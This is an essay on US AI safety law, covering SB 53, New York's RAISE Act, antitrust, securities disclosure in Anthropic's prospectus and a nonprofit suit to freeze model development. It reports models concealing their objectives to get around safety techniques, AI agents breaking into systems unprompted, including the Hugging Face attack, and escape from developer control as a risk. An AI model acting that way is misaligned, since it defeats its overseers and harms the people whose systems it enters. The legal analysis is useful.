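A company that makes a promise to the public has usually not made a contract, because nobody gave it anything in return, but breaking the promise can still violate deception law. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course *Hooked on Phonics*, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new version to existing customers. In 2004, it settled with the FTC and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

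The same case would be harder to make about Anthropic's commitment to pause. Gateway's customers had given the company their information under the old promise, and Gateway broke that promise before changing its policy. Anthropic announced its change before any pause was due.

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 1, 2026, makes some safety policies binding. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a biological weapon attack or a model's escape from its developer's control. When these developers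 release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety. A company can also weaken its framework, even just before one of the framework's rules becomes expensive to follow, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Vague wording can also let a company avoid legal consequences. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

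The duty to follow their own frameworks gives companies a reason to promise less, since an ambitious framework is easier to break. They can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would not necessarily violate the duty to follow the framework.

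It could still violate another part of SB 53, which forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose that a developer rates a risk as low and a catastrophe follows:

- If its staff believed the rating and had good evidence for it, the exception protects the developer.
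- If they believed it but had ignored a test that pointed the other way, the statement was honest but probably not reasonable.
- If they privately thought the risk was high, they did not make the statement in good faith.

Reasonable people could disagree about some ratings. If a court had to judge Anthropic's August rating for misalignment, both sides could quote METR, which agreed with the rating but criticised the evidence for it. The ban could also apply to exaggeration, for example if a company described its model as more dangerous than it believed to impress investors.

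New York's RAISE Act originally forbade developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the legislature replaced this ban with rules much closer to California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
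| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of a company covered by SB 53's main duties. A company that would lose far more by delaying a model might decide to pay it, although a public finding that the company had misled people about a catastrophe could cost much more than the penalty.

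Companies that promise to act together may also violate US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers that want to pause together would face less legal risk if a government required the pause or exempted it from antitrust law.

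### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before first selling them shares. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, and described its own safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour as "incomplete". It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned "may decline" as a result (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

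Securities law gives companies strong reasons to publish long lists of risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement about something important or left out a fact it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. But if the company properly disclosed a risk and the harm then happened, investors will find it hard to argue that they were misled.

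Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in these filings. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks its models are. Some critics also suspect that Anthropic wants its warnings to work as marketing, in which case it would have no reason to keep the list short.

The wording of a warning matters because courts can hold companies liable for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors continue a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet. They alleged that Alphabet had warned of possible security problems while already knowing about one in its social network, Google+. Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted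 in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic thus disclosed that its safeguards had already failed, while many of the filing's other warnings only describe what could happen.

Companies also have some protection when they state opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. For example, a developer that wrote "we believe the risk is low" could be liable if it had done none of the testing investors would expect to support that statement.

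### The suit to halt development

Investors can protect themselves by not buying the shares, but other people have no such choice, and some of them have used the prospectus as evidence against Anthropic. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

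The eight states accuse OpenAI of playing down danger, but the nonprofits argue that the companies' warnings are true. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose first plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, they write that "Defendants are not wrong". They cite Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning in an amended prospectus, which Anthropic had filed two days earlier, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning helps Anthropic if a shareholder sues after a catastrophe, but it also helps the nonprofits argue that everyone else faces a risk that nobody can insure.

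The suit relies mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for interference with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's river.

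Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits' loss may therefore allow them to sue, but it does not show that the companies did anything unlawful.

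The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but much weaker evidence of how large it is. Amodei's 25 percent estimate is about the future of AI in general, not the chance that Anthropic's next model causes a disaster. The nonprofits also quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies created". He may have been at least partly joking.

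Besides the warnings, the nonprofits describe incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems without being told to, including the attack on Hugging Face. A judge who accepts all of this would still have to weigh the effect of a freeze on the people who use the models, and freezing five US developers would not stop developers elsewhere. By November 13, no court had ruled on the suit and none of the companies had filed a response.

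### Does liability punish candour?

Some people worry that suits like this will lead companies to keep quiet, because a company that warns the public gives its opponents more evidence than one that says nothing. They argue that the public will then be less prepared, so courts should not hold warnings against the people who give them.

Opponents do use warnings as evidence. California points out that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the Hugging Face attack was therefore foreseeable. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman when she announced her suit. Altman had said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and Bird replied, "we refuse to accept that". But Altman was giving his opinion on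 which harms other people should put up with, not warning of a specific danger, and an elected official is entitled to disagree.

SB 53's good-faith exception and the *Omnicare* ruling give honest estimates some protection, mainly in suits over whether a statement was misleading. If someone sues because a model injured them, neither rule stops them from using the company's estimate to show that the company knew of the risk. The worry about candour is therefore more justified in these suits.

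Staying silent about risks may not be legally safer. Florida has sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Investors can sue over facts left out of a prospectus, and SB 53 penalises large developers that do not publish their risk assessments.

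Whether silence pays depends partly on whether the company's internal documents come out. Suppose that a model has injured someone, and that the company would lose the resulting lawsuit:

- 40 percent of the time if it had warned the public
- 20 percent of the time if it had stayed silent and nobody could prove that it knew of the risk
- 80 percent of the time if it had stayed silent and its internal messages showed that it knew

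If q is the chance that the messages come out, a silent company loses with probability:

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

This is less than 0.4 only if q is less than one third. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company with thousands of employees may be unwise to rely on secrecy. The truth is more likely to come out because courts can order companies to hand over internal messages and SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

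A company could also avoid creating the evidence by not testing for a danger. California law partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to warn about risks that experts could have known about, as well as those the manufacturers knew about. That works well for a drug that many scientists have studied, but less well for an unreleased AI model that only its developer can test. The incentive not to test is the best version of the argument that liability punishes candour. It supports requiring developers to test their models, because a company that has to run a test can't protect itself by choosing not to know the result.

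Little direct evidence shows whether lawsuits make AI companies say less. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages, which is how a company afraid of liability might behave. But Anthropic published its 93 pages of risks when OpenAI already faced about 80 suits by states and injured people, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). Securities law required much of that disclosure, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic would disclose voluntarily.

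Hospitals provide some evidence that candour can reduce lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's health system, which had begun telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. The rate of new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Other changes may have contributed to the fall, as may the offers of compensation, which AI companies do not usually make when they publish a risk report.

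Even if warnings make lawsuits more expensive, it does not follow that a warning should excuse the harm. A construction company that posts signs around the neighbourhood before using explosives still has to pay if the blast damages someone's house. If the signs cancelled its liability, it could shift the cost of its work to the neighbours just by warning them. A bystander who reads an AI company's warning is in the same position as the neighbours, because he cannot refuse the risk either.

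Legislators could protect candour more narrowly. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because people might otherwise not fix a broken staircase. Someone injured on the staircase can still sue. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a company's published risk estimates to prove fault, while letting them use its test results and incident records. But a jury might then not hear that a company had publicly called its model dangerous before releasing it. The rule would not protect false assurances, so California could still sue OpenAI for claiming that it kept its tests under constant oversight.
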